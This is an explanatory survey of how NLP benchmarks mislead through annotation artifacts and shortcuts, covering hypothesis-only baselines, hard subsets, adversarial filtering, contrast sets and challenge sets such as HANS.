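# Challenge Sets and Contrast Sets: Testing Language Models Beyond Held-Out Accuracy

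## What held-out accuracy measures and where it misleads

Hard subsets, challenge sets and contrast sets are tests for language models. Researchers build them because the usual score, accuracy on examples held out from training, can be high for the wrong reason. A model may have learned a quirk in how people wrote the examples, and by relying on it can score as well on the test as a model with the intended skill. Much of the classic evidence dates from 2018 to 2020, when researchers typically trained a separate model for each task on a large labelled dataset. Similar quirks have since turned up in multiple-choice benchmarks and in data that language models wrote.

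### The standard procedure

Held-out accuracy is the share of examples in a reserved test set that a model answers correctly, where "correctly" means in agreement with the gold label, the answer that the dataset records as right. In *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, Potts breaks the usual evaluation into five steps. Researchers create a dataset by a single process, then divide it into a training set and a test set with no examples in common and put the test set aside. They develop the model on the training set. They measure its accuracy on the test set only after development is over, and report the result as an estimate of how well the model generalises.

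Three tasks come up again and again in this field.

In sentiment classification, the simplest task, the model reads a film review and decides whether it is positive or negative. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) reprints a review that praises a film's premise and its many gags, then concludes that it "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". Its gold label is negative. The standard collection holds 50,000 labelled reviews from the film site IMDb, half for training and half for testing. In the notes to their *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) explain that they counted scores of 4 out of 10 or lower as negative and 7 or higher as positive, and left out the reviews in between.

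In natural language inference (NLI), the model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues included these examples in their instructions to about 2,500 crowd workers. For each photo caption, shown without the photo, a worker wrote one hypothesis per label. The resulting Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 sentence pairs. For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more people chose a label, and the gold label is the one at least three of the five agreed on. A later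 corpus, MultiNLI, followed a similar procedure but took its premises from nine sources of written and spoken English, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes.

In reading comprehension, the model answers a question about a passage. In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, the answer is always a stretch of the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) includes an example that pairs a paragraph on meteorology with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". Because a model may select slightly too many or too few words, researchers often score this task by F1, which gives partial credit for the overlap between the model's words and the recorded answer.

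A held-out score estimates how a model will do on more data of the same kind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this assumes the same process generates the training and test examples and the same sampling selects them. A random split satisfies this assumption.

Held-out accuracy is a good estimate of how a model will do on new examples of the same kind. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built a new SQuAD test set from fresh Wikipedia articles, with nearly the same instructions to crowd workers, and ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on it. Old and new scores differed by only 1.5 F1 points on average, even though teams had spent years competing on the old test set, which could have inflated their scores. The weakness of held-out accuracy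 is that it doesn't measure how a model will do on examples of a different kind.

Dataset builders guard against the simplest forms of memorisation. No film appears in both the training and test halves of the IMDb collection, so a model gains little by learning that a certain character's name goes with bad reviews. SNLI keeps each photo caption within one part of the data, and SQuAD does the same with each article. These splits don't remove patterns that come from the writers' habits, because the same pool of people wrote both the training and test examples.

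### Annotation artifacts

An annotation artifact is a pattern, left by the way people made a dataset, that lets a model predict the gold label without the intended skill. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for such patterns by hiding the premise from a classifier. Labels in natural language inference (NLI) describe the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than always choosing the most common label. This majority-class baseline is about a third, because the three labels are nearly equally frequent.

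The classifier was fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses correctly, against a baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it reached 53.9% on the test set with the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the one with other genres, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

The classifier labels about two thirds of SNLI correctly without the premise, but some of those answers are lucky guesses. If we assume, crudely, that it either finds a reliable cue or guesses at the baseline rate, then about half of the SNLI test set and a little over a quarter of MultiNLI contain a usable cue, which is still a lot for a test of inference.

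The cues make sense once one pictures a crowd worker who wants to finish quickly:

- **Entailment:** *animal*, *instrument* and *outdoors* give this label away. A safe way to write a true sentence is to make the caption vaguer, so that a dog becomes an animal and a guitar an instrument.
- **Neutral:** adjectives such as *tall* and *sad*, superlatives such as *favorite*, and clauses of purpose or cause. Workers added a plausible detail that the caption did not settle.
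- **Contradiction:** *nobody*, *no*, *sleeping*, *tv* and *cat*. Negation is the obvious device, sleeping rules out almost any activity, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the cats come from the many photos of dogs.

The instructions probably made things worse. In the two-dogs example, the sample answer for entailment contains both *animals* and *outdoors*, and the sample answer for neutral adds a purpose, "to catch a stick".

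None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier relies on many weak cues rather than any single word. Sentence length is another cue. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words and punctuation marks are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

A parallel study, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), suggests that these label cues arise when people write hypotheses to order. Three of the ten words it lists as most indicative of contradiction in SNLI refer to sleep. But on MPE, a dataset for which people judged sentence pairs rather than writing them to order, a model given only the hypothesis scored exactly the majority baseline.

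The hypothesis-only experiment shows that the data contains cues, but not whether a model that sees both sentences relies on them. A dataset that passes this test may still contain artifacts that a classifier can detect only by comparing the hypothesis with the premise. In SNLI, for example, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of other pairs.

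### Data written by language models

Labels can also be predicted from the hypothesis alone when a language model, rather than a crowd worker, writes it. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and had them write new hypotheses for some of SNLI's captions. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. Accuracy was 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's. The same kind of classifier reached 72% on the human-written originals.

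GPT-4 repeated itself far more than crowd workers would. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of the contradictions it wrote, which is over a fifth of them if the three labels are about equally common. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) report in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* that ten well-chosen words could classify each model's hypotheses with over 60% accuracy, whereas ten words barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

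The labels themselves were mostly fine. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. So the usual quality check, whether each example is correct, would have passed the GPT-4 data as slightly better than the original. An artifact is a fault of the collection, and every single example in it can be right. (They studied raw output. Many projects that generate data this way filter it afterwards.)

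The multiple-choice version of the hypothesis-only test hides the question and shows only the answer options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge where chance is 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, whose builders had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong options, and where chance is 10%. Without this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Researchers often test current models without first training them on the benchmark, and a model that has had no chance to learn a cue can be largely unable to use it, even though the cue is in the data.

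A model that succeeds on partial input is not always exploiting a shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the questions in ARC, a school science test, from the options alone. The researchers then read the step-by-step reasoning that three other strong models wrote on the same task. Some of it was shallow, such as picking the "messiest" number, but the models also recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question and answered correctly, its reconstruction matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, but working out a hidden question from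 four options is hardly a failure of understanding. Results from *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, support the distinction between solving an item from its options and exploiting a shortcut. Models did much better on items that they could solve from the options alone, but slightly worse on items that the toolkit flagged as containing a shortcut.

### Why a random split cannot reveal a shortcut

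A shortcut is a simple rule that a model learns from artifacts in the training data. The rule works on the held-out test but fails elsewhere, so the held-out test cannot detect it.

Suppose a collection of 10,000 film reviews is half positive and half negative, and the word "runtime" happens to appear in 90% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones. Researchers set aside 2,000 reviews at random as a test set and train a model on the rest. The model learns only to label a review negative if it contains "runtime" and positive otherwise. Because the split is random, the word predicts the label about as well in the test set as in the training set, and the model scores within a point or so of 90% without understanding the reviews. A larger test set from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of that score.

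A second model bases its predictions on what the reviews say and gets one in ten wrong. It also scores 90%, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two models.

Suppose someone rewrites each test review to reverse its verdict, without adding or removing the word "runtime". Every gold label flips. The first model's answers do not change, so it is right only where it was wrong before, and its accuracy drops from 90% to 10%. The second model should stay near 90%, provided the rewritten reviews are no harder to read. Most real models presumably combine some skill with some reliance on cues, and the held-out score does not show how much each contributes.

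Geirhos and colleagues trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the categories, because it had learned position rather than shape. As long as the test pictures follow the training arrangement, a rule based on position scores the same as a rule based on shape.

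Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, makes the same argument about language, using the word *not* as an example. Crowd workers often negate a sentence to contradict it, so a model learns to answer "contradiction" when there is a negation. A random split puts the same pattern in the test set, so this rule raises test accuracy too. But the rule gives the wrong answer for "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping", because the first sentence entails the second.

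### Three ways to test beyond the split

The remedies differ in where the new test examples come from. A hard subset contains the examples in an existing test set that a chosen model or group of models gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues made one for SNLI from the failures of their hypothesis-only classifier. People write or assemble a challenge set to probe particular phenomena, such as negation, regardless of how often they occur naturally. To make a contrast set, people who know the task edit one test example in several small ways that typically change the gold label. Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets to locate a model's boundary between labels near a real test example.

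Adversarial examples resemble contrast sets, but the input is edited so that the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not. Potts reproduces a well-known case from SQuAD. The passage is about quarterbacks, and the question asks who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answers John Elway, but switches to Leland Stanford when attackers add an irrelevant sentence that puts a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Such additions lowered the score of one of the strongest systems in that experiment from 81.1 to 39.4. A model that fails this kind of test reacts to a change that does not matter, whereas a model that fails a contrast set typically misses a change that does. Attackers also usually search for the weak spots of one particular trained model, but Gardner and colleagues want contrast-set editors to work without looking at any model's answers. Potts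 uses "adversarial" more broadly, for any test whose makers expect it to be hard, which would include challenge sets.

A test on another domain changes the source of the text but keeps the task the same. Miller and colleagues also built SQuAD-style tests from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The models lost 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 F1 points on average, while the human volunteers, who were the researchers themselves, lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. The models' larger drops show real weaknesses, but crowd workers wrote the new questions under almost the same instructions as the old ones. Any habits those instructions encouraged probably also appear in the Reddit and Amazon questions, so a model that relied on them could keep much of its advantage there.

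## Hard subsets: test items that a chosen model gets wrong

The easiest way to get a harder test is to run a model on an existing one and keep the examples it gets wrong, since this requires no new examples or labels. The result depends heavily on which model is used. Some researchers deliberately give the model only part of each example. Others run several good models and keep the examples that all of them get wrong.

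### SNLI-hard and MNLI-hard

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to split the SNLI test set. The examples it labelled correctly became the "easy" part, and the rest became the "hard" part, SNLI-hard. They split MultiNLI the same way to make MNLI-hard. Then they trained three strong models of the time on the ordinary training data, gave them both sentences, and scored them on each part separately. The table shows accuracy in percent. The MultiNLI figures are for the test set with the same genres as the training data.

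| Model | SNLI, full | SNLI, easy | SNLI-hard | MultiNLI, full | MultiNLI, easy | MNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model (DAM) | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN) | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The models scored 13.8 to 15.3 points lower on SNLI-hard than on the full test, and 12.9 to 16.2 points lower on MNLI-hard. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and owe most of their success to the easy examples. But easy examples make up two thirds of the SNLI test, so most of a model's correct answers would be on them even if it did equally well on the hard ones. For DAM, the share was about 73%. A model that used only the classifier's cues would repeat the classifier's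 answers and score 0% on SNLI-hard. DAM scored 69.4%, so it must have got a good deal of information from the premise.

The classifier's lucky guesses also put some examples without usable cues in the easy subset. On the same crude assumption as before, these make up about a quarter of the easy SNLI examples. The true gap between examples with and without cues may therefore be wider than the gap in the table.

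Later models lost less accuracy on SNLI-hard than earlier ones. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested six models on it. Compared with the full test, accuracy fell by 15.2 points for InferSent, a model from 2017, 10.2 for BERT, and 9.0 for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. RoBERTa still got 82.7% of the hard examples right.

Liu and colleagues also built a stricter subset without using any model's errors. They searched SNLI's training hypotheses for short word patterns that go with one label more than 80% of the time, and kept the test examples in which every such pattern points to a wrong label. In one, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring, and the hypothesis is about "a gentleman with no chest hair" who wrangles his way through a toilet seat. The word *no* suggests contradiction and *his way* suggests neutral, but the gold label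 is entailment. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on these examples and InferSent 58.9%, while both scored above 97% on examples where all the patterns point to the right label. Scores are probably lower here than on SNLI-hard because these examples contain a misleading cue, while many in SNLI-hard merely lack a helpful one.

Hard examples can still contain artifacts, and Gururangan and colleagues point out that filtering can even create one. For example, removing every contradiction that contains *no* leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue again. They also warn that easy examples test facts a model should get right, such as that a dog is an animal.

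In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed how much a hypothesis-only filter can miss. They made an artificial version of SNLI by copying every hypothesis three times, once per label, and replacing each copy's premise with the name of its label. A model that sees the premise can get every example right without any inference, even though a hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this data.

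They then looked for a similar problem in the real SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the examples the classifier had missed. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the word *camera* was enough to produce the correct answer, contradiction. The most similar training examples included captions of children smiling at a camera. So an example can count as "hard" because one shortcut fails on it, even if another shortcut works.

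### Sentences that four sentiment models all missed

Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, started from good models instead, because they wanted to know what still defeated them. They used six English datasets of sentences from news, hotel reviews, film reviews, product reviews, tweets and other short posts. On each dataset they trained four models:

- a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order;
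- a BiLSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions;
- ELMo and BERT, which had first learned from large amounts of general text.

They ran each model on the test sentences of the dataset it was trained on and collected the 1,113 sentences that all four models got wrong. After they threw out 277 with wrong gold labels, 836 remained, or 11.7% of the test data.

They also labeled the sentences by hand for linguistic phenomena, giving each one every label that applied. They found 185 sentences with mixed sentiment, 180 with non-standard spelling, 132 with idioms, 97 with negation and 58 with sarcasm or irony. Another 214 expressed no sentiment.

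Such counts don't show what makes a sentence hard, since a phenomenon can be common among the failures because it is common everywhere. For negation, Barnes and colleagues compared the failures with sentences that the models had classified correctly. The distance between the negation and the sentiment word was nearly the same in both groups. But the sentiment expression lay outside the scope of the negation, and so was unaffected by it, in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the misclassified ones. The models had apparently learned to ignore negation, which usually gives the right answer.

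To show how others could use the set, Barnes and colleagues compared two versions of BERT. Both learned from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the film-review dataset among the six, in which people had labelled each sentence and every phrase within it. One version trained on 8,544 labelled sentences and the other on 155,019 labelled phrases. Phrase training raised accuracy from 53.0% to 55.1% on the ordinary SST test and from 23.0% to 31.1% on the 836 hard sentences. The scores on the ordinary test look low because SST has five labels, from strong negative to strong positive.

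| Phenomenon | Trained on sentences (%) | Trained on phrases (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 836 sentences | 23.0 | 31.1 | +8.1 |
| Amplifiers ("really good") | 13.9 | 31.9 | +18.0 |
| Emoji | 33.3 | 50.0 | +16.7 |
| Reducers ("kind of bad") | 7.7 | 23.1 | +15.4 |
| Negation | 23.9 | 38.6 | +14.7 |
| Idioms | 13.7 | 23.1 | +9.4 |
| World knowledge | 14.9 | 21.6 | +6.7 |
| Mixed sentiment | 21.2 | 26.5 | +5.3 |
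| Comparisons | 11.7 | 13.3 | +1.6 |
| Creative word forms ("un-fricking-believable") | 18.5 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Irony and sarcasm | 20.8 | 18.8 | −2.0 |
| Shifters ("denied him the scholarship") | 33.3 | 24.4 | −8.9 |

Barnes and colleagues take this as evidence that phrase labels teach a model how words combine, since the model improved a lot on negation, amplifiers and reducers but not on irony. That is plausible, but some categories have very few sentences. Only 13 sentences contain reducers, so the gain there is two sentences. The loss on irony is about one sentence, and the loss on shifters is about four.

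### Zero by construction, and a pile of wrong labels

There is a bigger problem with the comparison, which Barnes and colleagues mention in a footnote. The BERT trained on SST sentences was one of the four models that chose the SST part of the set, 361 of the 836 sentences. It got all of them wrong, because otherwise they would not be there. Its 23.0% therefore comes entirely from the other 475 sentences, where it must have scored about 40%. (The BERTs that helped choose those sentences had trained on other datasets.)

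The phrase-trained BERT was not used to choose the sentences, so it could get any of the 836 right. Its lead of 8.1 points is about 68 sentences. It would have that lead if it only matched its rival on the 475 and got just 19% of the SST sentences right. A second copy of the sentence-trained model, trained from a different random starting point, would presumably get some of the SST sentences right too.

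The ordinary SST test gives a fairer idea of the improvement. The gain there was 2.1 points, or about 46 sentences, which is the number that only the new model got right minus the number that only the old model got right. The SST part of the hard set contains only sentences the old model got wrong, so it leaves out the new model's mistakes on sentences the old model got right. The way the set was made therefore accounts for part of the 8.1 points, and for an unknown part of the result in every row of the table.

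Choosing items that models get wrong also favours labelling errors, because a model that gives the true answer to a mislabelled example is marked wrong. Of the sentences that all four models missed, 277 (a quarter) had wrong gold labels. If those were the only wrong labels in all the test data, the overall rate of labelling errors would be just under 4%.

Labelling errors make up a larger share of the hard subset as models improve. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 examples in a two-label test are mislabelled. A model that gives the true answer 90% of the time misses 96 of the 960 correctly labelled examples and disagrees with 36 of the 40 wrong labels, so 27% of its apparent failures are labelling errors. For a model that gives the true answer 98% of the time, the figures are about 19 and 39, so the share rises to two thirds. Anyone who builds a hard subset from a strong model's failures therefore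 has to recheck the labels by hand, as Barnes and colleagues did.

### Filtering while the dataset is under construction

Researchers can use the same mechanism earlier, to decide which examples enter a dataset at all. The usual name for this is adversarial filtering.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests common sense by having a model read the start of a video caption or how-to article and pick the right continuation from four. The right ending comes from the original text, and a language model writes the wrong ones. To filter the wrong endings, Zellers and colleagues repeatedly split the data at random, trained BERT-Large on one part to tell real endings from generated ones, and replaced the generated endings in the other part that it spotted easily. They continued until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. Crowd workers then removed generated endings that seemed realistic.

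Zellers and colleagues repeated this filtering on a bigger scale because the filter for an earlier dataset, *SWAG* (2018), had left in artifacts that BERT could detect. That filter was a group of four shallow models, whose accuracy fell from 60% to nearly chance during filtering. BERT later scored 86.7% on *SWAG*, and it still scored 74.8% when Zellers and colleagues hid the context and left only the endings.

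For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a target label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds. When the model got one wrong, other workers checked the label, and only errors that passed this check entered the test sets. The researchers ran three rounds, first against BERT and then against two successively stronger groups of RoBERTa models.

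The models disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of the hypotheses. The checkers confirmed only about half of these disagreements as real model errors, or 9.5% of all hypotheses.

The selecting model is at a large disadvantage here as well. BERT scored 0.0% on the first round's test set, by design, while a RoBERTa model with the same training data scored 47.6%. RoBERTa models selected the items in the later rounds, and the order reversed. On the second round's test set, a RoBERTa model trained on the same data as the selecting group scored 19.3%, while a BERT model that had also learned from first-round data scored 32.6%. On the third, the corresponding scores were 20.4% and 33.4%. BERT's scores were about at chance, which is 33.3%, but they still beat those of a model that was more than four points better on MultiNLI.

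### Is a filtered test fair?

Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 test examples right, and only 10 of their 100 errors are the same. On a hard subset made from the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 90%. On a subset made from the second model's errors, the scores swap. A third model, closely related to the first and sharing 60 of the first model's errors, would score 40% on the first subset, though it may be just as good as the other two.

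Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial filtering because a new model can top the resulting benchmark by making fewer errors than the filter model or merely by making different ones, since the test leaves out examples that the filter model got right. A team could aim for different errors, for example by avoiding all the text that the filter model had learned from. Bowman and Dahl also argue that filtering can remove whole phenomena that the filter model has already mastered, so the test no longer covers the task. A low score by itself also proves little, because any model that makes errors would score zero on a benchmark of those errors.

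Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, measured these effects in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered the evaluation sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense with an algorithm called AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. For SNLI and MultiNLI, they first trained the filter model on a tenth of the training data and used it to turn every example into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on random portions of these lists and dropped the evaluation examples that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated these two steps until there were few examples left to drop. Finally, they trained all 18 models separately in the ordinary way and tested them on the remaining examples.

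Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when its own pretrained version had done the filtering, and none rose. The rest of the ranking was unstable too. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with a large version of DeBERTa, the strongest model in the study, all of them scored between about 35% and 45%, so close together that a few examples can move a model several places.

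When the filter was stronger, the original annotators had agreed less on the examples that survived it. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but this pattern is what we would expect from the arithmetic of label errors. They suggest that using several different filter models might spread the penalty more evenly, though it wouldn't remove the bias towards disputed examples.

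There is still a reasonable case for filtering, because it made the tests harder for nearly every model, not only for the filter and similar models. BERT-Large was the filter for HellaSwag and still scored highest among the models in 2019, with 47.3%, compared with 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT and 95.6% for crowd workers. The final human check probably helped BERT-Large by replacing some of the endings that had survived the filter. But if the filter had found only weaknesses specific to BERT, the other models should have done much better than they did. Hypothesis-only models also did poorly on the Adversarial NLI test sets, so the procedure at least removed the cues that had let such models do well on SNLI.

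Easy examples also make it hard for a conventional test to separate models that already get nearly everything right. Bowman and Dahl themselves calculate that detecting an improvement in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much test data as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

A filtered test can show that models not used in the filtering still fail on certain examples, if people have checked the labels. It is a poor basis for ranking models, especially when one of them is the model used for filtering or is closely related to it. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it.

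### SEA-NLI, a recent case

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tests inferences that depend on knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. For instance, a model needs to know that Golden Pillow is a variety of durian to infer that someone who buys one at a Thai fruit stall has not bought bedding. The dataset has a "normal" split of 1,443 sentence pairs and a "hard" split of 717, both in English and in the languages of eight countries. Averaged over 17 models, weighted F1, which combines the precision and recall for each label, fell from 81.9 on the normal split to 70.3 on the hard one in the regional languages, and from 84.1 to 70.9 in English. Strong commercial models also scored lower on the hard split. In the regional languages, GPT-5.4 fell from 89.9 to 78.7 and Gemini 3 Flash from 90.5 to 81.8.

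The procedure for building the hard split was closer to Adversarial NLI's than to SNLI-hard's, although the result looks like a modern SNLI-hard. A language model, GPT-5.2, wrote the pairs. The researchers then ran two filters on the English versions: a bag-of-words classifier and DeBERTa-v3, a strong inference model that they assumed to lack the cultural knowledge. If either filter labelled a pair correctly, GPT-5.2 rewrote it and the filters ran again, for four rounds in all. Pairs that got through only after rewriting form the hard split. Native speakers then reviewed the dataset and changed 8.9% of the labels.

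The normal split comes from pairs that passed in the first round, so it is not an unfiltered control group. Only 492 of 23,712 pairs passed, but the normal split has 1,443 because it keeps all three hypotheses for each premise. Roughly two thirds of the normal pairs therefore seem to be included only because they share a premise with a pair that passed, and at least one filter had labelled them correctly. In the hard split, both filters had mislabelled every pair. This difference in selection probably explains some of the gap between the splits.

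The rewriting also made the hard pairs longer, and their labels are unbalanced. A crude rule that guesses the label from the length of the hypothesis scores 54.0 on the hard split but 39.0 on the normal one, so the hard split contains a new artifact that the filters didn't remove. A rule based on word overlap does worse on the hard split, as the researchers intended.

Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to missing cultural knowledge, but one of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that this explains the gap between the splits. They gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the culture each pair came from and a short summary of the topic. On the normal split, its score rose by 2.8 points in the regional languages and 4.4 in English. On the hard split, where the missing knowledge should matter most, it rose by only 0.7 and 1.6. A summary may leave out the fact that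 a pair depends on, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that rewriting pairs until two models fail makes them harder in ways that have little to do with culture.

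## Challenge sets written around one linguistic phenomenon

Unlike a hard subset, a challenge set starts from its author's guess about how models go wrong.

Researchers first choose a phenomenon, such as negation, and predict the error that a particular shortcut would cause. For example, a sentiment model that only counts good and bad words should call "The food is not poor" negative. The researchers then write or generate many items that the shortcut gets wrong. "The food is poor" would be useless here because the word-counting model gets it right. Finally, they report results separately for each phenomenon, since an average over negation, idioms and word order would hide which of them the model can't handle.

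### From test suites to a translation challenge set

The idea is much older than today's models. *ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for automatic translation metrics, begins its history with King and Falkedal, who in 1990 tested how acceptable machine translations were in different domains. FraCaS, a hand-written test suite for inference, followed in 1996. Each of its sentence pairs exhibits one phenomenon, but the suite has very few examples of each phenomenon, as Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*.

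Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, adopted the method when neural networks were replacing phrase-based systems, which translate by combining phrases from a large stored table. They wrote 108 short English sentences whose closest French translation has a different structure. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes *Mary manque à John*, which swaps the two names. Nearly all the words occurred at least 100 times in the training data, so unfamiliar words would rarely explain a failure.

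Three bilingual judges answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and ignored any other mistakes. The table shows the percentage of successes, along with each system's BLEU score on an ordinary test set. BLEU is an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation.

| Type of difference | Phrase-based | Phrase-based, more French text | Neural | Google's neural system |
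|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms (such as verb agreement) | 16 | 16 | 72 | 65 |
| Demands of particular words (such as *miss*) | 42 | 46 | 52 | 62 |
| Sentence patterns (such as pronoun position) | 33 | 33 | 40 | 75 |
| All 108 sentences | 31 | 32 | 53 | 68 |
| BLEU on the ordinary test | 34.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | – |

The neural system beat the better phrase-based one by only 0.4 BLEU but by 21 points on the challenge set. The two phrase-based systems differed by 2.3 BLEU but by only one point on the challenge set. Some of the neural system's advantage on the challenge set may come from the choice of sentences, because Isabelle and colleagues drew partly on their extensive knowledge of where phrase-based systems fail.

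The detailed results are more useful to a developer than the totals. Google's system correctly translated all six sentences like "The girl whom he was dancing with is rich", where French has to move the preposition, and the other systems got none right. No system translated *miss* correctly. The plain phrase-based system translated three of the six common idioms correctly, while the neural system trained on the same data translated none. But many categories have only three sentences, so one sentence can change a category's score by 33 points.

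A set like this also tests only one direction of translation. A system translating English *know* into French must choose between *savoir* and *connaître*, but both verbs translate into English as *know*. *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) is a separate set for the reverse direction, created because of this asymmetry.

### HANS

The best-known challenge set for natural language inference is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) to test their suspicion that models judge entailment by shared words. A model that did this would correctly label "The judge was paid by the actor" as entailing "The actor paid the judge", but would wrongly give the same label if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge".

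They tested three versions of this shortcut, which they call heuristics. In the templates below, N stands for a noun, V for a verb, and P for a preposition or a conjunction such as *unless*.

| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise entails | A template on which this fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | The N1 V the N2 → The N2 V the N1 | "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" |
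| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The N1 P the N2 V → The N2 V | "The managers near the scientist resigned" → "The scientist resigned" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | P the N1 V1, the N2 V2 the N3 → The N1 V1 | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" → "The senators ran" |

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, like "The book read the student."

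Training on MultiNLI encourages a model to learn these rules. The training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model can handle those by learning a separate rule about negation.

Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so a model that relies on word overlap answers "entailment" on all 30,000 examples. It scores 100% on the half where entailment is correct and 0% on the other half, or 50% overall. A model that guesses at random also scores about 50% overall, but it scores about 50% on each half. The overall score doesn't distinguish the two models, so the results need to be split by the correct answer.

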